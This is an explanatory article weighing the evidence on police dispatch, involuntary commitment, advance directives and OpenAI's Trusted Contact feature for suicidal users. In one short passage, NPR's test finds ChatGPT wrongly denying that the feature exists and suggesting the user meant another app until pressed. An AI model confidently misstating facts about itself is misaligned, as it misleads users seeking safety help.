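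KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* cites a study in which suicide deaths among Americans aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower than expected in the years after 988 launched. Other things changed in those years too, so 988 may not have caused the drop. If it did, the cause could have been the millions of conversations rather than the small share that ended in a dispatch. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* noted that responders may save a caller's life, but that no study had yet shown that hotlines lower a community's suicide rate.

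A randomised trial that withheld ambulances from people who had attempted suicide would be indefensible, so better evidence may never come. Sending responders without consent to an attempt under way can be justified without a trial, because emergency medicine works if it arrives in time. The case is much weaker for people who have not acted, because it depends on a counsellor's prediction that they will and on whether the visit makes a later attempt less likely.

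### Facebook's police checks

Facebook was the first technology company to use this kind of dispatch on a large scale. In 2017 it began scanning posts and live videos for signs of suicidal intent, including concerned comments from friends such as "Are you OK?" Human reviewers assessed the flagged posts and, in urgent cases, contacted local emergency services. Facebook did not use the system in the European Union, where data protection law is stricter.

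In November 2017 Facebook reported that its detection software had led to more than 100 police or medical checks in the previous month. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people. Neither figure shows how many of the people were in danger, or what happened after the responders arrived.

*The New York Times* obtained police reports in 2018 that showed the programme's benefits and risks. In South Carolina, a Facebook employee gave police the coordinates of a man who was streaming a suicide attempt, and officers found him and got him to hospital. In Ohio, a woman told the officer who came to see her that she had no thoughts of suicide. He said that if she didn't go to hospital voluntarily, he would take her there. She may have been hiding her intentions, as people in danger sometimes do, but if the software was wrong, she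 had no way to prove it.

Unlike a chatbot, Facebook's programme mostly scanned posts that other people could already see. Someone who writes about suicide on a social network may hope that a friend will respond, whereas a chatbot user may have chosen the chatbot because nobody else would know.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers and adults

OpenAI treats the risk of self-harm differently depending on the user's age. For adults, it announced in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Its April 2026 statement does not repeat that exclusion, but it mentions the police only for an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. For self-harm, the strongest step it describes ChatGPT taking is telling the user to seek emergency help.

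OpenAI goes further for teenagers. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. In practice, only parents with linked accounts get alerts.

Alerting a parent avoids the police at first but may still lead to them. Gould, Lake and colleagues, in *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, studied 172 calls from people worried about someone else at imminent risk, usually a relative or friend. Drapeau reports that the caller or the counsellor contacted emergency services in 58% of these cases. In the Lifeline network's own figures, involuntary dispatches outnumbered voluntary ones when people called about someone else, while voluntary dispatches were slightly more common when people called about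 themselves.

The alert does not include the conversation, so a frightened parent may have little idea whether to sit down and talk or call an ambulance. Under the 988 Lifeline guide, counsellors deal with this problem by questioning the worried relative closely and, where possible, bringing the person at risk into a three-way call. A parent who receives an alert could ring 988 for this help, and the alert could include that advice.

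Extending police referral to suicidal adults would be a much bigger step. If OpenAI sent responders to 1% of the roughly 1.5 million users who may show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, that would mean about 15,000 dispatches a week, or 780,000 a year worldwide. This is about twenty times the rough estimate for 988 dispatches, and police would reach most of these people before any counsellor had spoken to them. In nearly two-fifths of the most dangerous calls to the crisis line, conversation alone reduced the risk enough that responders were not needed.

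### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She shot dead an educational assistant and five children aged 11 to 13 at her former school, and then killed herself.

OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. The company's vice president of global policy explained its response in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers had considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police because, it said, it did not see "credible and imminent planning". After her name became public, the company found a second account she had used and reported it.

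British Columbia gives a more damaging account in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not act on the recommendation. The allegation draws on whistleblowers and reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, and no court has ruled on it. The province wants OpenAI to pay some of its costs, including those of rebuilding the school, and to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. More than 30 survivors and relatives of victims have also sued. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal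 Code to make AI companies accountable.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company can treat a threat as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that this work had begun several months earlier, so the killings were not the original reason for it. She added that OpenAI would report the account it had closed in June 2025 under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds its software uses.

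A report to the police might have prevented the killings. Officers could have questioned her, spoken to her family or looked into her access to weapons. They might also have visited once, found no grounds to act and left, and any effect of that visit might have faded over the next eight months. The case shows that the old criteria could miss a future killer. To judge the new criteria, the public would also need to know how many other accounts OpenAI closed for similar messages and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone, but the letter includes neither number.

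### When a rule about violence reaches people in distress

The old criteria were too strict in one way, because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the target, method and timing. But those details helped reviewers distinguish plans from feelings. Without them, reviewers have to infer intent from tone, anger and repetition, which are common in distressed people who will never hurt anyone.

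Sending responders or alerting others could affect several kinds of users. A new father with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have intrusive thoughts about harming his baby and write about them because they horrify him. A woman who believes her neighbours are poisoning her may write that she will have to stop them. A bullied teenager may write that he wants himself and the whole school gone. The last message is the hardest to judge, because a few people who write such things are dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge killer also died by suicide, so a company cannot simply sort its users into those who threaten others and those who threaten themselves.

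The ratio of false reports to correct ones is at least as bad as it is for suicide, because mass killings are far rarer. Suppose 10,000 users a year write about violence without giving a target, means or time, and 10 of them would go on to attack someone. Reviewers who identified 9 of the 10 and correctly dismissed 95% of the others would report about 500 people who would have hurt nobody. A society might accept that to prevent nine attacks, but it should then include what happens to the 500 when it weighs the harms and benefits.

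Being on the wrong side of this line has severe consequences for a distressed user. If reviewers read the teenager's message as suicidal, OpenAI gives him crisis resources and perhaps alerts his parents. If they read it as a threat, OpenAI may close his account and call the police. He would then lose the place where he was confiding just as officers set out for his home. The officers would arrive expecting a possible attacker, making the visit more dangerous for him than if they expected a suicidal teenager.

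OpenAI's use of mental health experts should prevent some of these mistakes, but the experts can only interpret what the user has already written. If there was time, a trained person could join the chat and, as a 988 counsellor would, ask the teenager whether he had a plan, was exaggerating or wanted to die. If the company still decided to call the police, it could tell them about its doubts as well as the threat, and ask for a mobile crisis team to go too where one exists.

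## What happens to people after forced intervention

Officers who answer a crisis call can take the person to hospital, where a doctor may commit them. The danger continues after discharge, so this is the safe choice many people assume it to be only if it also lowers the person's risk of dying in the weeks after they leave.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

*Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) followed all 72,275 people discharged from involuntary care in Swedish hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Over a median of 4.4 years, 2,104 of them (2.9%) died by suicide. The rate was highest just after discharge.

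| Time since discharge | Suicides per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval) | Roughly how many died by suicide in that time |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 2,941 (2,537 to 3,407) | 1 in 400 |
| First three months | 2,086 (1,881 to 2,312) | 1 in 190 |
| First year | 1,321 (1,237 to 1,413) | 1 in 75 |
| First five years | 738 (705 to 773) | 1 in 28 |

The first-month rate was about 198 times that of the general population. Hospitals commit people who are already at high risk, so this does not show that involuntary care is dangerous. Swedish law allows such care only for someone with a severe mental disorder who urgently needs psychiatric treatment and refuses it or cannot consent. Many of these patients would also have been in danger at home.

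In the first month after discharge, involuntary patients died by suicide at about the same rate as psychiatric inpatients in general, which suggests that these weeks are dangerous for anyone leaving a psychiatric ward. Over five years, their rate was 57% higher. That gap could come from more severe illness, the experience of coercion, or avoiding services afterwards. Grossmann and colleagues state that their study describes the risk and cannot identify its cause.

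*Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that these patients were doing worse five years later, but they may have been more ill from the start.

Doctors also struggle to tell which patients will die by suicide soon after leaving. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* (Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 140 Swedes who died by suicide within three months of leaving a psychiatric ward, half of them within 32 days. In 110 cases the records included a doctor's last overall judgement of suicide risk, and in 75 of those the doctor had not considered it elevated. Neither that judgement nor involuntary care predicted how soon the person died. Everyone in the study had died, so it cannot show whether involuntary care changed the chance of dying. Berge and colleagues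 suggest prompt follow-up for every discharged patient, not only those who seem most at risk.

### Letting chance choose the doctor

A randomised trial would avoid comparing unlike groups, but it would be unethical to commit or release people at random. Emergency departments in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, come close to doing this by accident. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses this near-random assignment to estimate how commitment affects people. Emanuel and Bolotnyy are economists, and Welle is a data scientist for the county.

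In Allegheny County, a worried relative or neighbour can call a hotline, where an official decides whether to authorise an evaluation. Police officers and doctors can order one themselves. The police take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor must examine them within two hours. If the doctor concludes that mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others, the hospital can hold them for up to five days. A court can extend this to 20 days, and later to 90 or 180.

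With so little time, the next free doctor usually takes the case, so whether a patient is committed can depend on who is free. After adjusting for hospital and shift, the researchers found that doctors near the lenient end of the range committed 64% of the people they evaluated, compared with 93% for doctors near the strict end.

Suppose a lenient doctor commits 64 of 100 patients and a strict doctor on the same shift commits 93 of 100. Patients were assigned to the doctors by chance, so the two groups should be about equally ill. The strict doctor's 29 extra commitments are judgment-call cases, patients whom some physicians would commit and others would release. If the strict doctor's group has 0.29 more deaths per 100 patients, commitment raised the risk of death in those 29 cases by one percentage point (0.29 ÷ 29).

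The researchers applied this logic to 424 doctors and the first evaluations of 16,630 adults aged 18 to 64, between June 2014 and the end of 2023. They measured each doctor's tendency to commit from the doctor's other cases. Economists call such a measure an instrument, meaning something that affects who gets the treatment but should not affect the outcome in any other way. The estimate is a ratio:

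effect of commitment = (rise in deaths with stricter doctors) ÷ (rise in commitments with stricter doctors) = 0.008 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.010

That is one percentage point. The researchers estimate that about 43% of the people evaluated were judgment-call cases, but they cannot say which people these were because each patient saw only one doctor.

### More deaths and more criminal charges

In these cases, commitment increased both of the harms it was supposed to prevent. The confidence intervals below come from the paper's standard errors.

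| Outcome within three months | If released | If committed | Increase in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) |

The best estimate is one extra death for every 100 judgment-call commitments, but the true figure could be anywhere from one in 500 to one in 55. A simple comparison of committed and released patients in the same data showed no significant difference in either outcome. That comparison could have missed the harm if commitment helped other patients, or if doctors committed people who were at lower risk in ways the data did not record.

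The result for deaths is the less certain of the two. It combines suicides with overdoses, many of them accidental, so it does not show that suicide increased. Such deaths were also rare, with only about 0.4% of all released patients, or roughly 15 people, dying this way within three months. The 1.1% in the table is a statistical estimate for the judgment-call cases among the released patients, so the claim that commitment "nearly doubles" the risk depends on two uncertain numbers.

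Emanuel and colleagues reran the analysis in many ways. The estimated effect was always an increase in deaths, but in three versions it fell to between 0.5 and 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. One of these versions counted deaths whether or not the person had already faced a criminal charge. The estimate for violent-crime charges was more robust. It rose to 4.6 points when they left out cases referred by the police, who might have arrested some of the people whom doctors released.

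### Lost work and housing

Someone whom the police take to hospital without warning may have no chance to call their employer. Among the people evaluated who had employment records, more than half had worked in the previous year. In judgment-call cases, commitment reduced earnings in the quarter after the evaluation by an estimated $1,128, from about $1,253 to about $125. The plausible range for that reduction is wide, from roughly $160 to $2,100. The loss seemed to fall mainly on people who stayed more than five days.

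Commitment also appeared to lead some people to use homeless shelters. Among those who had not used a shelter in the past year, it raised shelter use in the first month by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%. This finding is weaker because it just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The estimate stays about the same size for five months but becomes less certain.

The researchers found no clear increase in outpatient visits or filled prescriptions for antipsychotic drugs, the kind of lasting treatment that might still have made commitment worthwhile. They could measure these only for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They also found little support for the idea that patients lost their tolerance for drugs in hospital and then overdosed. Lost work and housing are plausible causes of the extra deaths, but the study does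 not show that the people who lost jobs or homes were the ones who died.

### What the critics say

The writer Freddie deBoer demanded a retraction, arguing in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* that the committed patients did worse because they were sicker to begin with. He is right that serious mental illness was more common among them. But the study compares patients who happened to get strict doctors with patients who happened to get lenient ones, not committed patients with released ones. Recorded traits such as age, earlier emergency visits and the reason for referral did not predict which kind of doctor a patient saw. Unrecorded differences could still bias the result, but only if sicker patients tended to reach stricter doctors within the same hospital and shift.

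His better objection is that doctors affect patients in ways other than commitment. A doctor who is quick to commit patients might also be worse at calming people down, or give less useful advice to those who go home. No statistical test can rule this out. If so, the study still shows that seeing a stricter doctor was dangerous, but commitment may not be the only reason.

deBoer also doubts that doctors can be ranked from lenient to strict, since one may worry most about suicide and another about aggression. Aftab, in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, put this and other objections to Welle, who answered that doctors' tendencies were fairly constant across different kinds of patients. The paper's own charts show a looser relationship. Doctors who were strict with one group were usually stricter with another, but only moderately so, partly because many had seen few patients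 of each kind. A more reassuring check is that the results were similar when the researchers measured strictness separately for people who had attempted suicide and for everyone else.

Welle replied to concerns about the small number of deaths that a sample too small to detect an effect would not have produced a significant one. This reply is incomplete, because when a study has just enough data to detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The true harm may therefore be smaller than one death per 100 commitments.

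The estimated increase in the risk of death has varied a little between drafts. The conference abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is involuntary hospitalization working?* (2025) reports that the risk more than doubled, while the July 2025 paper reports that it nearly doubled. Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), an October post by the researchers on the New York Fed's blog, repeats the July figures. Welle told Aftab that he wanted to repeat the study in other places, which may be difficult because only about half of American states have usable counts of commitments. A commentary, *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization*, calls for systematic data collection for this reason.

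A replication elsewhere could well give a different answer. Allegheny's doctors commit 78% of the people they evaluate for the first time. The rate may be this high partly because, in 2012, a man whom staff had considered for another evaluation shot nine people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. Where doctors commit fewer people, the borderline patients may be sicker and have more to gain from commitment. On this evidence, judgment-call commitments in Allegheny probably did more harm than good, though how much more is uncertain.

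### Whom hospital may help

The study does not cover people whom every doctor would commit. It also excludes voluntary patients, people evaluated before, and anyone under 18 or over 64. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*, the researchers warn against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. Individuals can benefit even if the average patient does not. According to Welle, deBoer credits a hospital stay with saving his life.

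The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, who interviewed Welle, proposes a practical rule in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*. If some clinicians would commit a patient and others would reasonably discharge them, it is better to discharge. This reverses the "better safe than sorry" approach that American clinicians learn. But a doctor working alone may not know that a colleague would disagree. North Carolina requires a second physician to agree to a hold within 24 hours, which would reveal some of these disagreements.

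Little direct evidence shows which patients benefit. Emanuel and colleagues checked whether the effect of commitment depended on a patient's predicted risk, but the results were too uncertain to be useful. Welle suggested to Aftab that a hospital stay may help people who respond especially well to medication, or who have the means to withstand a disruption at work. He also thought a stay might be quite helpful in clear-cut cases, which the study could not test.

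Emanuel and colleagues report that a 2022 study of Californians who had come to emergency departments after harming themselves found no clear evidence that hospitalisation reduced suicide risk. The study adjusted only for recorded differences between patients, so it could have missed a benefit if hospitals admitted people who were in greater danger for reasons not in the records.

Patients at high risk of suicide will not necessarily benefit from forced care. In Sweden, Grossmann and colleagues found that a personality disorder was about twice as common among the involuntary patients who died by suicide as among the others (13.8% against 6.5%). This is a reason to offer patients with a personality disorder more care, but it does not show that a longer forced stay would have saved those who died.

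### Feeling coerced and later suicide attempts

The way a hospital admits someone may also affect their later risk of attempting suicide. In *Perceived coercion during admission into psychiatric hospitalization increases risk of suicide attempts*, Jordan and McNiel analysed data on 905 American inpatients whom researchers had assessed every ten weeks for a year after discharge. Two-thirds had felt coerced into hospital, and 168 of the 905 (19%) attempted suicide during the year. After adjustment for other known risk factors, the odds of an attempt were 1.29 times as high among patients who had felt coerced (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.54), which corresponds to attempts by about 20% of them and 16% of the others.

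The study cannot prove the causal claim in its title. Hopeless or frightened patients may be more likely both to feel coerced and to attempt suicide later, and statistical adjustment rarely removes such differences completely. But if feeling coerced does contribute to later attempts, hospitals could prevent some of them without committing fewer people, because patients feel less coerced when staff listen to them and tell them the truth.

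### Would more alerts do the same harm?

A chatbot company under pressure to do more would probably lower its threshold for alerting someone outside the conversation. If it already acts on the clearest cases, the added alerts would mostly concern people whose danger is uncertain. The Allegheny study found that commitment did harm in uncertain cases, which seems to be an argument against the added alerts. But several steps separate an alert from commitment, and the argument may fail at any of them.

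Someone in Allegheny became a judgment-call case only after a witness was worried enough to report them, or the police or a doctor stepped in. A message that a classifier can't assess with confidence is much weaker evidence of danger. Many of the people who send such messages would never reach a hospital, and a doctor would send others home at once. A few would be in obvious danger that the software missed because they wrote in an unusual way, and an alert could lead to effective help for them.

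An alert may lead a frightened parent to call a hotline like Allegheny's, where officials authorise 84% of calls and doctors commit 78% of the people they evaluate. At those rates, roughly two in three calls may end in commitment. Relatives made the referral in an estimated 63% of judgment-call cases, compared with 49% of all evaluations. An alert to a relative could therefore prompt the kind of referral that most often led to a judgment-call commitment in Allegheny.

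Most people who get an alert will presumably call or visit first, and a worried phone call does not make anyone lose their job or home, as hospitalization can. It may even protect the person, as the friendly letters in Motto and Bostrom's trial seemed to. The contact could still damage the relationship. Emanuel and colleagues heard many accounts of people cutting ties with whoever had referred them for evaluation. But a friend whom the user has chosen for this role is less likely to seem like a traitor than a relative who called the authorities.

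Emanuel and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of an alert when they studied the evaluation itself. The county assigns hotline calls to officials at random, and some officials authorise 73% of them while others authorise 95%. Using the same method as before, the researchers estimated that being sent for an evaluation raised the death rate by 0.6 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 2.3 points to an increase of 3.5, so the evaluation could have prevented deaths, had no effect or been more harmful than commitment.

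The net effect of sending more alerts depends heavily on what the recipients do. Suppose a company sends 1,000 extra alerts, and 50 of them end in a judgment-call commitment. If the Allegheny estimate applied, those commitments would cause about half a death on average within three months. To offset this, the other 950 alerts would have to prevent only one death per 1,900 alerts, and timely calls from friends might well achieve that. If 500 of the alerts ended in commitment instead, they would cause about five deaths, and the other 500 would have to prevent one death per 100 alerts.

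The case against extra alerts is therefore strongest when the alerts go straight to the police, who can take a user whose risk is uncertain to hospital before anyone has talked to them at length. It is much weaker when the alerts go to a friend the user chose, with advice to call the user first and to ring emergency services only if an attempt seems close. Companies could find out what their alerts lead to by asking recipients a week later whether they had talked to the user, called the police or taken the user to hospital.

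## Crisis decisions made in advance

Before a company can alert a friend of the user's choosing, the user has to name one, preferably while well. Psychiatry has been testing a similar idea for about two decades. Patients who have been through a crisis often know what helped and what frightened them, and they can write this down for others to act on next time.

### Three kinds of document

A psychiatric advance directive sets out a person's instructions for a future mental health crisis. The person can write it alone, and it may cover medication, the choice of hospital and who should make decisions for them. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Californian template that also covers what might make a crisis worse and what calms the person down, such as music. Many directives name someone to call. In a research review reported by Psychiatric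 News (2022), 69% of the articles described directives that did so.

A joint crisis plan is similar, but the patient and the treatment team write it together and both sign it. A self-binding directive goes further, because the patient asks clinicians to override their refusal in a later crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient cannot revoke it in the situation for which they wrote it. It is also called a "Ulysses contract", after Homer's hero, who wanted to hear the Sirens' deadly song. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

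People can use these documents to request force or to refuse it. Thomas Szasz, who opposed all involuntary commitment, proposed a "psychiatric will" in 1982 so that people could reject coercive treatment in advance, according to *Advance Statements for Black African and Caribbean people (AdStAC)*. The documents' legal weight varies by country. In England, doctors can generally treat a detained patient despite an advance refusal, while German doctors must respect specific refusals in a valid directive even if they think the patient will suffer as a result.

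### Do the plans reduce compulsion?

*Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, by Henderson, Flood and colleagues, reports the first English trial of these plans, which had encouraging results. The trial enrolled 160 people with psychosis or bipolar disorder from eight community teams. Of those offered a plan, 13% were later admitted or treated compulsorily, compared with 27% of the others.

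A much larger trial did not replicate this result. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, randomly assigned 569 people from 64 English teams to a joint crisis plan or usual care. All had been in a psychiatric hospital in the previous two years. Later, 18% of the plan group and 20% of the usual-care group were admitted compulsorily, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Relationships between patients and clinicians were slightly better in the plan group, but this was one of several secondary outcomes and only just reached statistical significance.

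*Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference between the trials to the clinicians. In the first, a senior nurse known to most of the teams ran the planning meetings, and most clinicians took part in the decisions. In the second, the facilitators were more junior and unknown to the teams. Thornicroft and colleagues found signs that some sites had folded the plans into routine reviews that paid little attention to what patients wanted. The explanation is plausible, but researchers proposed it after seeing the results. The larger trial may also better predict what happens when an organisation introduces plans widely without first winning over the staff.

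A patient can also get help with a crisis plan from someone outside the treatment team. In a Dutch study, *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014), 10% of patients who made a plan with a clinician were later admitted under a court order, compared with 16% of those who made one with a patient advocate and 26% of those with no plan.

In France, the helpers were peer workers, people with their own experience of mental illness whom services train and employ to support others. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. All had been in hospital involuntarily within the past year but had the capacity to decide whether to join the trial. Over the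 next twelve months, 27.0% of those offered a peer worker's help with a directive had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group, a difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 22).

Total admissions hardly changed. In the control group, 79 people went into hospital, and all of them had at least one compulsory stay. In the directive group, 70 people went into hospital, 17 of them only voluntarily. The programme seems to have made hospital more acceptable to some patients.

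The directives cannot explain the whole effect. At the control group's rate, about 78 of the 196 people in the directive group would have had a compulsory admission, but 53 did, which is 25 fewer. Only 29 people used a directive in a crisis, and staff followed it for 22 of them, so following the directives could have prevented compulsory admission for at most 22 people. Some of the benefit may have come from talking with a peer worker, which the trial did not arrange for the control group. The psychiatrists also knew who was in each group, and this could have influenced their decisions about admission.

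Pooled results favour the plans. The meta-analysis that Tinland and colleagues used as their benchmark combined five earlier trials and found a 25% reduction in compulsory admissions. When one trial that lost many participants was excluded, the estimate fell to 22% and was no longer statistically significant. NEJM Journal Watch describes a broader Dutch meta-analysis of four approaches, covering 13 trials and 2,970 patients. According to *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, it found that advance statements reduced involuntary commitments by 23%, more than community treatment orders did.

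These trials mostly enrolled people with psychotic or bipolar disorders and were designed to study hospital admission, not suicide. They support the idea that planning ahead can reduce compulsion, but they cannot show whether a chatbot alert would save lives.

### Which self should decide?

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder writes in March that doctors should take him to hospital if he becomes manic, whatever he says at the time. In June he is manic and refuses to go. He wrote the instruction remembering how earlier episodes had harmed him, but if doctors follow it now, he will lose his liberty while objecting.

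Defenders of self-binding trust the March decision because he made it calmly and from experience. Some add that forbidding him to make such a commitment would be paternalistic. Critics ask why an earlier wish should outrank a later one, since people are normally free to change their minds. If mania alters him enough, the directive may even look like one person consenting on behalf of another. Critics also cite Mill's view that a contract to become a slave is void, because nobody can use their freedom to give it away.

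*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 academic articles on the subject. Of these, 38 included the argument that the directives promote autonomy, and 26 included the argument that they diminish it. Both arguments can be right, because autonomy can mean living by one's own long-term plans and values, or doing what one wants at the moment. Taking the man to hospital in June supports the first kind of autonomy but restricts the second.

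Their preferred solution is a directive that takes effect only when the person has lost decision-making capacity. Such a directive doesn't override a refusal by someone who still has capacity, so the comparison with slavery is much weaker. However, many patients write these directives to get treatment early, and someone becoming manic may keep their capacity until much of the damage is done. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts are usually meant to apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. As a partial remedy, two members of Stephenson's team have proposed that patients list their own signs of lost capacity. The man might write, for example, that he starts giving his savings to strangers.

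Many people with bipolar disorder are less troubled by the puzzle than philosophers are. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed 565 people's responses to an online survey that the British charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of these respondents, 82% supported self-binding, mostly because they thought illness distorted their thinking. One supporter, who had already given staff permission to detain them, wrote that "it gives back the power to me".

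Another 12% rejected the idea. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and expected a psychiatrist to insist on treating it anyway.

The survey probably overstates support. Only about 6% of the charity's mailing list completed it, and the question opened with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. But supporters were more likely to have experienced coercion themselves, since 36% of them had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of opponents.

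These views may not apply to everyone who is suicidal. Severe bipolar episodes often differ sharply from the person's normal state, but suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours, or last for years in someone who is otherwise thinking clearly, so it may be much harder to say which self is the well one.

### Why people rarely have a plan that works

Patients like advance directives, but uptake has stayed low, even in the United States and Scotland, where the law provides for them. Writing one takes time and can mean reliving past crises. In the French trial, 55% of patients offered a peer worker's help wrote a directive, compared with 7% of the control group, who received full information about directives and could write one at any time.

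A finished directive can still be useless if nobody can find it. Roa Contreras and colleagues note that first responders may not have access to it, and so may take someone to a hospital that person wanted to avoid. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* argues that training and peer support cannot solve this problem, and proposes digital directives. According to *Digital advance care planning with severe mental illness*, poor access also adds to clinicians' scepticism, because a directive seems pointless if nobody can open it in a crisis.

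Some clinicians also doubt that a patient can foresee the next crisis. Others fear blame if something goes wrong, whether they followed the directive or ignored it. But patients who wrote a directive may stop using services if staff do not take it seriously. In the French trial, staff followed most of the directives that patients used in a crisis, and far more people never wrote a directive than had one that staff did not follow.

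A chatbot company has an advantage because it can store a user's crisis plan in the same system that detects the crisis, but it still has to get users to make a plan.

### How OpenAI's Trusted Contact works

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was considering an option for ChatGPT to contact someone on a user's behalf in severe cases. It began to offer this as Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. The process has six steps:

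1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives an email address and, ideally, a phone number.
2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role. The feature works only if they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
3. Software looks for conversations in which the user seems to be talking about suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern.
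4. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the conversation, with a target of under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no transcript or details of the chat.

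OpenAI's sample message also warns that the system may have misread the conversation, and tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* recommends asking plainly about suicide, listening without rushing to solve the problem, and agreeing on a time to talk again. It advises contacts to call emergency services if the danger seems immediate, and suggests trying another trusted person if they can't reach the user. This advice is sensible, but a user who meant to tell one friend may find that two people know, or that the police have come.

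OpenAI states that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. Even if reviewers meet their target, the contact may be asleep or at work when the message arrives, so the feature is better suited to helping someone through a difficult week than to stopping a suicide attempt already under way.

### NPR's test of the feature

In September 2026 NPR tried to find out how people learn that Trusted Contact exists. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen a notice about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague then opened a new account, and the app offered her a choice of voices but didn't mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, ChatGPT said it couldn't see any such feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted.

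OpenAI told NPR that the feature does not yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode, which may explain some of the confusion. A spokesperson described "good adoption" but gave no numbers. She said ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when a user who is typing seems suicidal and in serious distress.

That suggestion could help, but it comes at the wrong time for an advance decision. A directive has authority because the person wrote it while thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside tried the setup and found it simple, but thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset.

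People who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could get them past that belief, or replace a trained clinician who helps a patient work out whom to name. She still saw the feature as one more chance to connect people with human support.

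### What the user cannot choose

Trusted Contact resembles the part of an advance directive that names someone to call. The table compares the two more fully.

| Decision | What a directive can record | What a Trusted Contact user can set |
|---|---|---|
| Who should hear about the crisis | One or more people, and who may visit | One adult |
| What counts as a crisis | The person's own warning signs | Nothing, because OpenAI's software and reviewers decide |
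| What the contact learns | Whatever the person wants them to know | Nothing, because OpenAI writes the message |
| What should happen next | Preferred treatment, place and ways of calming down | Nothing in ChatGPT, though the user can talk to the contact beforehand |
| What must never happen | Refusals, which the law may let doctors override | Nothing |

OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* encourages users to discuss with their contact in advance what kind of check-in would help, such as a phone call. A user could also ask the contact not to involve the police. But ChatGPT keeps no record of the agreement, and the alert, which may arrive a year later, mentions emergency services without reminding the contact of what they agreed.

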